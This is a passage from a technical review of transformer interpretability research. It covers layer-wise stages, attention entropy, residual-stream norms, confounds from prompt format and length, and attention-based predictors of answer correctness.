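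Individual heads provide more direct evidence for detokenisation. Lad and colleagues built 16-token inputs in which the last four tokens either formed a single word or didn't. In Pythia 2.8B, one head in layer 2 moved information between the word's tokens, and the last token attended most strongly to the first. The pattern was absent when the tokens were unrelated. This shows that detokenisation happens in an early layer, but not that it occupies the whole stage.

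The deletions also don't separate feature engineering from prediction ensembling. Middle layers tolerated both deletion and swapping, and swapping did less harm. If two neighbouring layers can run in either order, the later one can't depend much on the earlier one's output. This fits a gradual change over many layers better than a strict sequence of steps. Moving a layer across half the network would test the order of the stages better than swapping neighbours. The existing interventions distinguish only three regions, so evidence for the boundary at the midpoint has to come from decoding.

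*Sparse Growing Transformer* offers less evidence linking its phases to functions. It masks individual heads rather than whole layers, and all the high-entropy heads it masks are in the first two layers, so masking them tests at most the first phase.

### The change at mid-depth

The decoding results agree well about the middle of the network. Lad and colleagues applied the logit lens at every layer and found that output entropy stayed high through the early and middle layers, then declined steadily from around the midpoint. They also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to the residual stream, to judge whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle and then fell. Information about meaning is therefore available well before the model uses it to make a confident prediction.

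Neurons follow a similar division. Lad and colleagues classified MLP neurons by how their output weights affect vocabulary scores. Prediction neurons strongly promote a few tokens, and suppression neurons strongly demote a few. Prediction neurons appeared around the midpoint and peaked at roughly 85 per cent of depth, after which suppression neurons overtook them. This classification uses only the model's weights, so a prompt's format and length can't affect it.

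Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found the same change with different tests. When they used the logit lens to answer multiple-choice questions from each layer, accuracy in the larger models stayed mostly flat until 40 to 60 per cent of depth and then rose steeply. Early layers might store their predictions in a form that the final unembedding can't read, so they repeated the test in three models with the tuned lens, which trains a separate translation for each layer, and saw no meaningful difference.

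Mix-Compress-Refine has no boundary at this point, so the clearest change in what researchers can decode falls in the middle of a single phase. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues acknowledge the delay and suggest that the MLPs need time to process the compressed signal, but they do not count it as a separate phase because no massive activation appears or disappears there. The scheme's boundary at 85 per cent has better support, because next-token prediction improved most sharply after it in several models and it coincides with the peak in prediction neurons. The decoded predictions show no comparable change at the first boundary.

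Their other argument concerns embeddings, the vectors used to classify or retrieve texts. When they repeated Skean and colleagues' 32 tasks on larger models, performance peaked between 25 and 75 per cent of depth, where it was 10 to 20 per cent better than in the early and late layers. They attribute this to compression. But the compressed phase covers 65 per cent of the network, so a peak in the middle would very likely fall inside it even if compression had no effect.

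Su's gated model predicted text well with almost no sink or compression valley, so either it divides its work differently or massive activations don't mark where the work changes. Deleting the model's layers one at a time would help show which is true.

### Do later layers compute anything new?

Csordás and colleagues are more sceptical about the second half of the network. They argue that later layers mainly refine the output probabilities and don't compose new computations, so deeper models make poor use of their extra layers. They also found a shift near the middle of the network, from computation that matters for future tokens to computation for the current one. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues cite this as independent support for distinguishing the late compressed phase from the final one. However, a shift at mid-depth fits Lad and colleagues' midpoint better than a boundary at 85 per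 cent.

Some decline in influence on future tokens follows from the architecture. A layer's output for one token can affect later tokens only through attention in the layers above it. In an 80-layer model, layer 20 has 60 layers above it, layer 60 has 20, and the last layer has none. This predicts a gradual decline, so an abrupt change halfway up would need another explanation.

The probe results give some support to Csordás and colleagues. Probes for word meaning and the right answer do worse in later layers, whereas they should do better if those layers produced new information about either. The later layers seem to convert information already present into a form that the unembedding can use. However, these probes test fairly simple classifications, so they don't show whether late layers compute intermediate results in multi-step problems. Refinement can also still be essential, as the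 damage from skipping late layers of Llama 3.1 70B indicates.

Experiments by Zhou and colleagues suggest that late layers also differ in another way. They trained small eight-layer models in which some layers used an equal mix of their own value vectors and the first layer's. Doing this in layers 2 to 4 barely lowered the loss, from 2.739 to 2.734, while doing it in layers 6 to 8 lowered it to 2.702. Replacing the values in layers 6 to 8 entirely with the first layer's lowered it to 2.696. The last three layers therefore worked better when their heads copied early information about the tokens than when they copied values computed from the current stream. This is stronger evidence of a distinct late stage than the entropy curve is, but it comes from models trained with the change and may not describe how a standard transformer works.

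### What repeated layers show

Looped models run some of their layers or heads more than once with the same weights. If a layer's depth determines what it does, the benefit of repeating that layer should also depend on its depth.

Lad and colleagues took blocks of five consecutive layers and ran each layer in the block twice, without retraining. Repeating blocks in the second half of the network made the final predictions more concentrated, and repeating those at 80 to 90 per cent of depth also improved benchmark scores. These results fit a sharpening stage and provide behavioural evidence that the entropy curves lack.

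*Sparse Growing Transformer* builds repetition into training. After a period of normal training, it ranks layers by average attention entropy and starts with a deep layer among the highest-ranked ones, then extends the looping towards shallower layers. In each chosen layer, only the two heads with the highest entropy repeat. If $S$ is that pair and $x^{(0)}$ is the stream after ordinary attention, each extra pass computes

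$$x^{(k)} = x^{(k-1)} + \sum_{h \in S} \mathrm{Attn}_h\big(x^{(k-1)}\big)$$

and the MLP reads the result of the last pass.

With up to three passes, a model with 573 million parameters averaged 36.41 per cent on the benchmarks, compared with 35.39 for a standard model and 35.82 for one that repeated three whole blocks. It took 1.8 per cent more computation to train than the standard model, while the block-repeating model took 16.4 per cent more. At 1.2 billion parameters, the best version led the standard model by only 0.33 points. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of these differences may be noise.

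A smaller experiment is more useful for locating stages. It repeated one component once, at one of three depths in a 16-layer model, and measured the fall in perplexity from the standard model's 23.97:

| Repeated component | Layer 2 | Layer 8 | Layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole block | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| All attention heads | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Two highest-entropy heads | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
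| Two lowest-entropy heads | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.18 |

Depth made almost no difference for the two highest-entropy heads. Low-entropy heads were nearly as useful in layers 2 and 8, but much less useful in the last layer. The results therefore give some reason to treat the last layer as different, but none to place a boundary between layers 2 and 8. They are also hard to reconcile with the idea that low-entropy heads are idle. Repeating a head that adds almost nothing should have almost no effect, unless the head changes during training to take advantage of the extra pass.

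The theoretical case for choosing high-entropy heads is weak. It rests on the idea that repeated passes settle faster when tokens attend less to themselves, and it uses a bound of roughly $N e^{-\bar H/N}$ on the total attention that $N$ tokens give themselves, where $\bar H$ is the average entropy. For 1,000 tokens, the bound is 1,000 if entropy is zero and 994 if attention is perfectly even, but the true total for even attention is about 7.5. The bound is so loose that it is nearly the same for the heads the method selects and those it leaves out.

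In the trained looped model, the same head can attend to different words on different passes, which complicates any scheme based on depth alone. In two example texts, a head in layer 2 first spread its attention over many words, including grammatical ones. On later passes it shifted towards words relevant to the answer, such as "carbon" in a science question. Its weights stayed the same, and only the stream it read had changed. Two examples can't establish a general pattern.

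During training of the 573-million-parameter model, the entropies of heads within a deep layer diverged early and then drew closer together, while those in shallow layers diverged steadily. *Sparse Growing Transformer* interprets the divergence as heads taking on different functions, and concludes that deep layers mature first. Consistent with this, adding loops to deep layers before shallow ones gave a higher average on four benchmarks than the reverse order (43.49 against 42.75). But head entropies also diverge if some heads become attention sinks sooner than others, and that divergence would be weak evidence that their functions differ.

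### Fixed boundaries and variable strength

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report that the transition in Pythia 410M occurs at layer 5 whatever the input. They also ran their set of models on 5,000 examples each of code, web prose and competition mathematics, and got curves very similar to those for grade-school problems.

Much of this stability is expected. A BOS token's residual stream is the same for every prompt, so its norm curve carries no information about the text that follows. A boundary defined by that curve is a property of the model, and finding it at the same layer for arithmetic and poetry is not evidence that the model processes them in the same way.

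Much the same applies to the entropy curve that *Sparse Growing Transformer* found across 11 tasks. The paper calls attention entropy an intrinsic architectural characteristic, partly because two Qwen3 models with the same number of layers and heads also have very similar entropies head by head, while Llama 3.2 1B has a different pattern. But the two Qwen3 models also share a developer and probably much of their training, so the comparison doesn't show that architecture alone causes the similarity. Whether it comes from architecture or training, a curve shape common to all tasks is a property of the model, and only departures from it can reflect the input. If a layer's normalised entropy averages 0.30 over many prompts and is 0.36 on one of them, only the 0.06 difference might reflect that prompt.

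Sink strength varies in this way, mainly in the middle and late layers. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues compared the texts with the strongest and weakest sinks among 20,000 web texts. In the early layers of Pythia 410M, mixing scores hardly differed between the two groups. Bloom 1.7B and Qwen2 7B behaved similarly. The similarity between the groups is partly expected, since a sink can't vary much before the massive activation that creates it.

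The paper describes the variation as an adaptation to the complexity of the input, which goes beyond the evidence. The texts were selected by sink strength, so they were guaranteed to differ in it, and the only finding is where in the network the difference occurs. The comparison doesn't measure complexity separately, so the texts could have differed in length or repetition instead, both of which affect how much attention the first token receives.

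## Do the profiles follow the task or the format of the input?

Only departures from a model's usual layer profile can reflect the input. Those departures are hard to interpret across benchmarks, because benchmark inputs differ in length, layout, vocabulary and final token as well as in task.

*Neural Activation Patterns Across Language Model Architectures* (2026) ranks combinations of model and task by attention entropy, and mathematical reasoning takes the top four places and five of the top ten. The paper attributes this to "fundamental computational complexity inherent to mathematical reasoning tasks". But the highest value is 231.94, which a single set of attention weights could reach only by covering about $10^{100}$ tokens. The values must therefore be totals over many tokens or heads, and totals grow with prompt length. A head that spreads its weight evenly has a total entropy of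 148 nats over a 50-token prompt and 230 over a 70-token prompt. If the mathematics prompts were 20 tokens longer than the others, the difference in length alone could produce such a ranking.

### Twenty-four benchmarks through one model

Wang and colleagues ran the questions from 24 English benchmarks through Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with no template or instruction around them, and measured attention entropy and sparsity at the last token of each question. They averaged the attention heads before computing entropy and didn't correct it for length. They defined sparsity as the share of entries in the token's vector with a magnitude below 0.01.

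They had separately sorted the benchmarks by what most of their questions require. Eight, such as SciQ (school science), mainly test recall of facts. The other sixteen, such as MathQA (word problems) and LogiQA (logic questions from civil service exams), mainly require inference or calculation.

The profiles didn't separate knowledge benchmarks from reasoning benchmarks. Sparsity in the lower layers showed a clearer pattern across benchmarks than attention entropy did, but that pattern had little to do with the two groups. LogiQA, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and PIQA (physical common sense) had some of the highest values. The mathematics benchmarks were in the middle, and the lowest values came from both groups. The difference between the groups wasn't significant (p = .19), but with groups of eight and sixteen, a two-sided test reaches significance only at an AUROC of about 0.75,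 so it could easily miss a moderate difference.

Wang and colleagues then looked for what explained the order of the benchmarks, using average sparsity in layers 0 to 3. The share of tokens containing digits or mathematical symbols was almost uncorrelated with sparsity (−0.09), while average prompt length was moderately correlated with it (0.43). But when they corrected for length, using its relationship with sparsity within each benchmark, the order barely changed (the rank correlation of 0.92 mentioned earlier). Benchmarks with long prompts therefore tend to have higher sparsity mostly for reasons other than length.

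The final token mattered far more. Ending every prompt with the same "Answer:" line cut that correlation to 0.37 and moved the benchmarks' values closer together. The difference between knowledge and reasoning benchmarks was still not significant (p = .21).

This makes sense for the lowest layers, where the stream consists of the token's embedding plus the output of only a few blocks. Questions that end in a question mark all start from one embedding, and those that end in a full stop from another. Adding the suffix makes every prompt start from the colon's embedding.

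Wang and colleagues applied this control only to sparsity in four layers of one model, not to attention entropy or the norm. Attention entropy probably also depends on the final token, which supplies the query, but they didn't test this. The suffix also signals that an answer comes next, as well as equalising the final token. By layer 3, attention has had few layers in which to move information from the question to the colon, so the loss of the original order there doesn't rule out differences between tasks in higher layers. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusion about knowledge and reasoning from lower-layer sparsity.

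### Why a fixed cut-off partly measures the norm

The suffix control didn't measure the norm directly, but sparsity with a fixed cut-off depends on it. If a vector doubles in length without changing direction, every entry doubles, so an entry of 0.008 becomes 0.016 and no longer counts as near zero. Sparsity falls even though the relative sizes of the entries haven't changed.

The size of the effect is easy to estimate if the entries follow a normal distribution around zero. When their root mean square is well above 0.01, the sparsity $S$ of a vector $x$ with $d$ entries is

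$$S \approx \frac{0.008}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)} = \frac{0.008\,\sqrt{d}}{\lVert x \rVert}$$

so it is inversely proportional to the norm. A vector with an RMS of 0.1 has a sparsity of 8 per cent, and one with an RMS of 0.2 has a sparsity of 4 per cent.

This may be one reason the benchmarks differed most clearly in the lower layers. If one benchmark's vectors are 20 per cent longer than another's, sparsity differs by 1.3 percentage points at an RMS of 0.1, but by only 0.07 points at an RMS of 2. The stream grows with depth, so the same relative difference in norm barely affects sparsity in the higher layers.

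The dependence is only partial, since a massive activation can lengthen a vector enormously while changing just one or two of its entries, which leaves sparsity almost the same. Two vectors of equal length can also differ in sparsity if one concentrates its length in fewer entries. Setting the cut-off at a fixed fraction of each vector's RMS would remove the effect of length and leave only these differences in shape. (The paper's equation defines sparsity on the output of the whole layer, but elsewhere it describes the measure as the share of near-zero feed-forward activations. If it used those, the cut-off would depend on their size instead.)

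### Swapping the templates

Wang and colleagues' second control concerned a different measurement, the accuracy of linear probes. They trained the probes on four multiple-choice benchmarks to predict the correct option from the last token's vector before the model answered, using Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. On the knowledge benchmarks, SciQ and BioMixQA (biomedical questions), accuracy rose through the middle and late layers. On LogiQA and MathQA, accuracy for Llama and OLMo stayed close to the score from always guessing the most common option. Qwen's best accuracy was 18 points above that baseline on LogiQA and 11 points above it on MathQA, but its gain on SciQ was 69 points.

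At first, the knowledge and reasoning benchmarks had separate templates. The knowledge template presented the question and options and asked for one letter. The reasoning template also asked for a thought process inside tags, and ended with an empty thinking section and the opening of an answer field. This difference could have caused the gap in probe performance, so the team ran all four benchmarks under both templates. Averaged over the three models, the probes still did better on the two knowledge benchmarks under either template.

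Within each template, the prompts have the same instructions and ending, so this is good evidence that the templates don't explain the whole gap. The questions still differ in other ways. Wang and colleagues point out that wrong options in a knowledge question often name a different thing altogether, while those in a calculation may be near misses. A probe would also be expected to miss an answer that the model would need several written steps to work out.

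The swap did change attention. Under the reasoning template, the final token put more weight on the instructions and response cues, while the share on the question and options stayed nearly the same. Since attention weights sum to one, the extra weight must have come from the remaining tokens. The attention sink is an obvious candidate, but if a model has no BOS token, the first word of the template may become the sink, and its weight then counts as attention to the instructions.

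Wang and colleagues reported shares of attention in this experiment, not entropy. An invented example shows how much the two measures can differ. Under a short template, the final token puts 0.6 of its attention on a sink, 0.3 evenly over 60 question tokens and 0.1 evenly over 5 labels. Under a longer template, it puts 0.5 on the sink, the same 0.3 on the question and 0.2 evenly over 40 instruction tokens. Its entropy rises from 2.29 to 3.00 nats, or from 0.55 to 0.65 after dividing by the log of the number of tokens. The head's attention to the question hasn't changed, but someone looking only at a plot of its entropy would think it had become much less selective.

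### Delimiters, capitals and chat templates

Other direct tests of formatting tend to measure where attention goes. *Think in Sentences* (2026) inserts a delimiter between sentences and measures how much attention the last token of each sentence places on it. On grade-school mathematics problems, the delimiter received far more attention than the average token in the sentence, and more than ordinary punctuation. A researcher who adds separators to tidy a prompt may therefore be adding new targets for attention.

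Capital letters can have a similar effect. In *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (2026), changing only the letter case of target text shifted attention towards it, with a sharp peak at layer 24. Unusual capitalization often splits a word into more tokens, so part of the increase may come from having more positions to attend to. Text added around the content also affects attention. *Route-Induced Density and Stability (RIDE)* (2026) compares the same prompts with and without an added tag or instruction. In Mistral, both additions increased the share of attention on keywords from the prompt's subject area.

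The most extreme case comes from an image generator. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) gave the model the prompt "An apple", which has two content tokens, along with five tokens from a chat template. The template tokens received 76 per cent of the attention from the image to the text, and the pattern persisted with more complex prompts and in other languages. This shows that template tokens can become sinks, but the figure may not carry over to a chat model, because in this model parts of an image attend to text.

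Adding worked examples to a prompt changes the input more substantially while keeping the task the same. In *Enhancing Cross-task Transfer of Large Language Models via Activation Steering* (2025), prompts with examples had higher matrix-based entropy than prompts without them in almost every layer. That study's matrix has one row for each prompt's last token, whereas the matrix for the measure discussed earlier has one row for each token of a single prompt. The examples therefore made the last-token vectors of different prompts more varied, but this result is not evidence about the compression valley within a prompt.

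Two studies keep the template out of the attention calculation. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) compares attention with and without a chat template. It leaves out the template tokens and rescales the weights on the user's text, the response and the BOS token to sum to one. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) has models count words in a list and calculates entropy over only the list positions. Weight on the instructions or the BOS token doesn't by itself change this entropy. But rescaling hides how much weight the template receives, so a study should report that share alongside the entropy.

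Formatting can still affect the computation when it is excluded from the measurement. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, found that deleting stopwords, articles and commas lowered scores on a test of general knowledge and on a long-document benchmark, even when they deleted only tokens that were irrelevant to the question. *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025) reports that adding a string of meaningless tokens improved reasoning. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, intervened on punctuation tokens and found that GPT-2's performance depended on them in several layers, while DeepSeek's depended on them much less and Gemma's did not depend on them.

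A profile that changes with punctuation may reflect a real change in processing, but it would be a mistake to attribute that change to the task. If a model processes a multiple-choice layout in a distinctive way, every task in that layout will show the effect, whether it involves recalling a capital city or solving an equation. Delimiters also carry massive activations in some models, so removing a full stop can change the norms even if the meaning of the text stays the same.

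### Words, formulas and variation within a response

Once a model starts writing, its own tokens become another source of variation. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* measured attention entropy and output entropy for 97,995 tokens that Qwen models wrote while solving mathematics problems. The correlation was only −0.19, so either measure accounts for less than 4 per cent of the variance in the other. The paper then split the tokens at the median of each measure within a response, and plotted the most frequent words in each of the four groups:

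| | Low attention entropy | High attention entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Low output entropy | Routine reasoning words: "so", "because", "equation" | Words for operations and relations: "divide", "minus", "part" |
| High output entropy | Planning words: "Maybe", "Wait", "First" | Pieces of formulas: "frac", "sqrt", "theta" |

The planning words suggest that the two entropies should not be treated as one kind of uncertainty. At "Wait", a model may have many plausible continuations while its attention is concentrated on a few earlier tokens. The plots show how often a word appears in each group, not its average entropy, so the groups are less informative about individual words.

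The mix of tokens is a serious confounder when comparing tasks. Suppose that formula tokens have a normalised entropy of 0.5 and ordinary words 0.3 (again, invented values). A response in which 20 per cent of the tokens belong to formulas averages 0.34, and one with 60 per cent averages 0.42. The averages would differ even if the model processed each kind of token the same way in both responses. Notation can have the same effect, since "frac" and "sqrt" are commands from the typesetting language LaTeX, and a model that writes fractions with a slash produces different tokens for the same mathematics.

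The norm also varies with the kind of token. Zhang and colleagues found that high norms in the later layers of Qwen3-8B occur mainly on words that direct the flow of reasoning, not on words about the topic. A response could therefore have a higher average norm because it contains more such words, not because the model processed each word more intensively.

Wang and colleagues avoided some of these problems by comparing right and wrong answers within the same benchmark. They had Qwen2.5-7B answer questions from SciQ, MathQA and LogiQA using a single prompt, which included an instruction to identify the relevant facts first. They measured attention entropy at layers 3, 14 and 22, using 101 evenly spaced positions from each response. They excluded truncated responses and those without a readable answer.

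Average entropy differed little between right and wrong answers, although right answers showed a clearer drop near the end. The variation in entropy within a response distinguished them better. Its standard deviation was larger in wrong answers on all three benchmarks, and the difference was significant in layers 3 and 22. In layer 14, it was significant only for MathQA and LogiQA. Sparsity showed no consistent difference.

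On SciQ, the team reported the effect as Cliff's delta, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer varies more than a randomly chosen right one, minus the chance of the reverse. It was 0.42 in layer 3, 0.14 in layer 14 and 0.45 in layer 22. Adding one and halving gives AUROCs of about 0.71, 0.57 and 0.73. The separation is real but modest, and it probably rests on few wrong answers, since the model gets about 94 per cent of SciQ questions right under ordinary prompts.

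Because the prompt is shared, the template can't explain the extra variation in wrong answers, but length might. Taking 101 positions from every response aligns short and long responses, but maximum entropy still rises as the context grows. For example, if a head always spreads its weight evenly over the visible tokens, then after a 100-token prompt its entropy has a standard deviation of 0.20 over a 100-token response and 0.48 over a 500-token one. If wrong answers tend to be longer, some of their extra variation may come from this effect. Dividing each value by the log of the number of visible tokens and comparing answers of equal length would test this. Comparing answers with the same share of formula tokens would test whether formulas contribute to the variation.

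### Crossing tasks with templates

To separate the task from the template, a researcher has to run every task under every template. The entropies in this table are invented:

| | Template 1 | Template 2 | Effect of template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 2.0 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Task B | 2.1 | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| Effect of task | 0.1 | 0.1 | |

A study that tests task A only under template 1 and task B only under template 2 finds a difference of 0.7 and might well attribute all of it to the task, although 0.6 comes from the template. The data would not show the error, because that would require the two missing combinations, task A under template 2 and task B under template 1.

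In this example, the task effect is the same under both templates. If task B scored 3.0 under template 2, the task effect would be 0.1 under one template and 0.4 under the other. The researcher would then have to report both, because the task effect would depend on the template. Testing more templates would help show whether such a result is specific to one layout. *Isotropy Cliffs* (2026) uses four versions of each question, with the same content and options but different spacing, delimiters, capitalization and structure.

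Wording also needs to be controlled for. Ali and colleagues gave each of their tasks two wordings, such as "How can the story be continued?" and "Which could be a continuation of the story?", to rule out surface features as an explanation for the differences in output-entropy profiles. This is a weak test because the two wordings are so similar. A stronger test would train the classifier on some wordings and test it on others that share few words with them.

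Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, shows how much a crossed design can change a conclusion. Her subject was evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Earlier studies had trained linear probes to distinguish benchmark questions from user requests, but benchmark questions also have a distinctive layout. Devbunova therefore added user requests that another model had rewritten as benchmark questions, and the opening turns of a dialogue benchmark as a substitute for tests in free-form language. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as a test, using the last token's vector at layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B:

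| Prompts | Layout | Probe trained on the usual contrast | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Structured | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Openings from a dialogue benchmark | Free-form | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| User requests | Free-form | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | Structured | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The usual probe had learned to recognise the layout. Rewriting user requests in formal, academic language without changing their structure had almost no effect, so the tone wasn't responsible. The ending of the prompt seems to have mattered here as well. Some rewrites accidentally included answers, such as in a filled-in "Answer:" field, and removing the answers raised the share that the probe classified as tests from 55–70 per cent to 94–95 per cent.

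The second probe's success is harder to interpret because the probe may have learned to recognise one benchmark's style. It was trained on all four kinds of prompt, but the free-form tests all came from a single dialogue benchmark. A probe that detects evaluation in general should also work on free-form tests from a source outside its training data. None of these probes used attention entropy or the norm, but their input was the last-token vector whose length is the norm, and layout can dominate that vector's direction.

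Changing the task while keeping the content fixed gives more encouraging results. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) gave six models the same texts or images under different instructions, such as asking for a story's topic or its emotion. The last token's vector differed only slightly between instructions in the early layers and much more in the late ones. The largest part of the difference was a shift, meaning that the same vector was added for every text or image. Applying the fitted shift to a single layer's vector under one instruction moved the model's answers towards those it gave under the other. The fitted transformations also stayed largely the same when they reworded the target instruction, which suggests the change follows the instruction's meaning and not just its exact words.

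They didn't report norms separately, and a constant shift wouldn't change every norm by the same amount. For example, adding a vector of length 50 at right angles to vectors of length 100 and 120 gives lengths of 111.8 and 130. The gap shrinks from 20 to 18.2, even though the instruction added the same vector to both. So if the effect of task on norms varies with the template in a crossed experiment, that is weak evidence that the model processes the tasks differently under each template.

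### Length, final token and shuffled content

Even a fully crossed design leaves differences between the tasks' questions. Task B may have longer questions than task A under both templates, which could account for the remaining 0.1 in the invented example. Matching average lengths isn't enough, because two sets with the same average can have very different distributions. Devbunova divided benchmark questions into 30 length ranges and sampled the same number of user requests from each. She measured length in characters, but a study of attention entropy should match token counts, since formulas often use more tokens than prose with the same number of characters.

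Using the same template for both tasks usually gives them the same final token. If the template puts the question last, adding the same suffix to every condition can make the final tokens match. Measuring at several positions, such as the end of the question and the end of the prompt, would also show whether a difference depends on the position.

The last control shuffles the tokens of each question and leaves the template and the ending in place. This preserves the vocabulary and the exact length but destroys most of the meaning. Suppose shuffling lowers the value for task A from 2.0 to 1.8 under template 1, and the value for task B from 2.1 to 1.9. The difference of 0.1 between the tasks remains, so the model doesn't need to understand the questions to produce it. If the difference disappears instead, it depends on word order. That would support a link with comprehension but wouldn't show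 that the difference reflects reasoning.

Shuffling experiments suggest that attention depends heavily on surface features. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) measures how closely models agree on which parts of a document receive attention. Among Pythia models, agreement was 0.83 on real text, 0.72 on the same text with shuffled words and 0.60 on random tokens. In a related comparison, agreement between profiles from different documents was only about 0.02, far below the 0.60 for random tokens. Much of the pattern these models share therefore doesn't require meaningful text. The exact differences are less certain because the paper limits every input to 2,048 tokens, which cover fewer characters of scrambled text than of ordinary text.

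Some layer profiles depend heavily on word order. *Probing Geometry of Next Token Prediction Using Cumulant Expansion* (2025) decoded predictions at each layer and computed statistics that contribute to the entropy of those predictions. On ordinary prompts, these statistics rose through the middle layers, levelled off and fell slightly near the end. On shuffled prompts, they stayed mostly flat. Shuffling preserves the tokens and the prompt length, so vocabulary and length can't explain the pattern. Attention entropy and residual-stream norms need the same test, with the template and final token held fixed, before a difference between benchmarks can count as a difference in processing.

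## Attention entropy as a predictor of correct answers

Wang and colleagues found that average attention entropy differed little between right and wrong answers within single benchmarks, although it varied more for wrong answers. But they averaged the heads in each layer. In *Attention Head Entropy of LLMs Predicts Answer Correctness*, Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026) kept every head separate and trained a classifier to combine them. Their method, Head Entropy, estimates the probability that a model's answer is correct.

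### From attention weights to a probability

Suppose a model reads "What is the capital of France?" and writes "Paris". For each head $k$ and token $t$, Head Entropy computes the 2-Rényi entropy of the attention weights, the variant that squares each weight. It then averages over the $T$ tokens of one section of the text, which can be the question, the model's written thinking or the answer:

$$\bar{H}_k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H^{(2)}_{k,t}$$

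This leaves one number per head. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so every answer becomes a list of 1,024 numbers, however long it is. Logistic regression turns the list into a probability:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_k \beta_k \bar{H}_k\Big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training sets the coefficients $\beta_k$ and the constant $b$ using answers already marked right or wrong. A penalty on the total size of the coefficients pushes many of them to exactly zero, so the classifier ignores the corresponding heads.

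The coefficients can be positive or negative, so the classifier can use differences between heads that an average would miss. Suppose one head has a coefficient of 3 and another has −3. If the first head's entropy rises by 0.2 nats and the second's falls by 0.2, their average doesn't change, but the predicted probability rises from 50 to 77 per cent. Head Entropy can therefore work even where a layer's average entropy does not predict correctness, so its success is not evidence that a dip or rise in the layer profile means anything.

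### Results on three datasets

Ostmeier and colleagues tested three Qwen3 models and two Llama 3 models. TriviaQA asks general-knowledge questions without any supporting text. HotpotQA supplies about 1,240 tokens of passages and asks questions that require combining facts from them. MedMCQA consists of multiple-choice medical questions. For each dataset, they sampled 50,000 training questions and tested on between 4,183 and 17,944 others. (Qwen3-32B has no HotpotQA results.)

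The main baseline was Lookback Lens, an earlier detector that also trains a logistic regression on one feature per head. Its feature is the ratio between a head's attention to the context and its attention to newly generated tokens, so it measures where attention goes, while Head Entropy measures how widely attention spreads. Lookback Lens needs generated tokens, so it can't make predictions from the question alone. For those predictions, the closest baseline was a logistic regression on the final layer's hidden states. The table gives average AUROCs, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

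| Model | Same dataset: Head Entropy | Same dataset: Lookback Lens | Other datasets: Head Entropy | Other datasets: Lookback Lens | Question only: Head Entropy | Question only: hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
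| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Average | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.63 |

The paper's headline percentages are relative gains. The 8.5 per cent improvement over Lookback Lens on unfamiliar datasets is a rise from 0.70 to 0.76, and the 17.7 per cent improvement when predicting from the question alone is a rise from about 0.63 to 0.74. The advantage on unfamiliar datasets is around 0.1 for the two smaller Qwen models but only 0.01 for Qwen3-32B.

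Within a dataset, the predicted probabilities were well calibrated, often differing from the observed accuracy by less than 10 percentage points on average. A classifier that ranks answers well on another dataset may still be poorly calibrated there. Llama 3.2 3B answered 43 per cent of MedMCQA questions correctly but 17 per cent of HotpotQA questions, so a classifier trained on MedMCQA could rank HotpotQA answers well while giving nearly all of them too high a probability.

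### Length and answer format

Ostmeier and colleagues varied how they averaged over tokens, how many layers they included, the strength of the penalty and the amount of training data. Training on about a fifth of the data gave nearly full performance, and the signal wasn't confined to the last layer. They also repeated the comparison with a looser definition of a correct answer. These checks show that the result doesn't depend on one arbitrary setting, but none controls for length, question type or difficulty.

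Head Entropy doesn't normalise for length, and the Qwen3 models wrote about 200 to 520 tokens of thinking, on average, before they answered. If a model writes more thinking for questions it is likely to get wrong, even a head that always spreads its weight evenly will have higher entropy during those answers, and so help predict errors. Training the same classifier on just the lengths of the question, thinking and answer would show how well length alone predicts errors.

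Answer format is another possible cue. All three prompts specified a short answer in a fixed format, followed by a certainty from 0 to 100. The HotpotQA prompt specified one to five words, but the Llama models' answers averaged 48 tokens. The main scoring rule required an exact match with the reference answer, so a long sentence containing the right name counted as wrong. The looser rule required an F1 score (a measure of word overlap) above 0.5, which tolerates only small deviations. A 30-word answer that contains a two-word reference scores 0.125. On this dataset, the classifier may partly be predicting whether the model followed the format.

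On MedMCQA, Head Entropy separated Qwen3-8B's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.95, although the model got only 39 per cent of the questions right, when guessing among four options would give 25. For Llama 3.1 8B, which got 50 per cent right, the AUROC was 0.74. It would be surprising if attention predicted so precisely which of a weak model's answers were correct. Formatting failures may explain the result. If many of Qwen's answers were marked wrong because they didn't repeat the chosen option word for word, as the prompt required, the classifier had an easier task than detecting wrong choices. Scoring formatting failures separately would show whether this happened.

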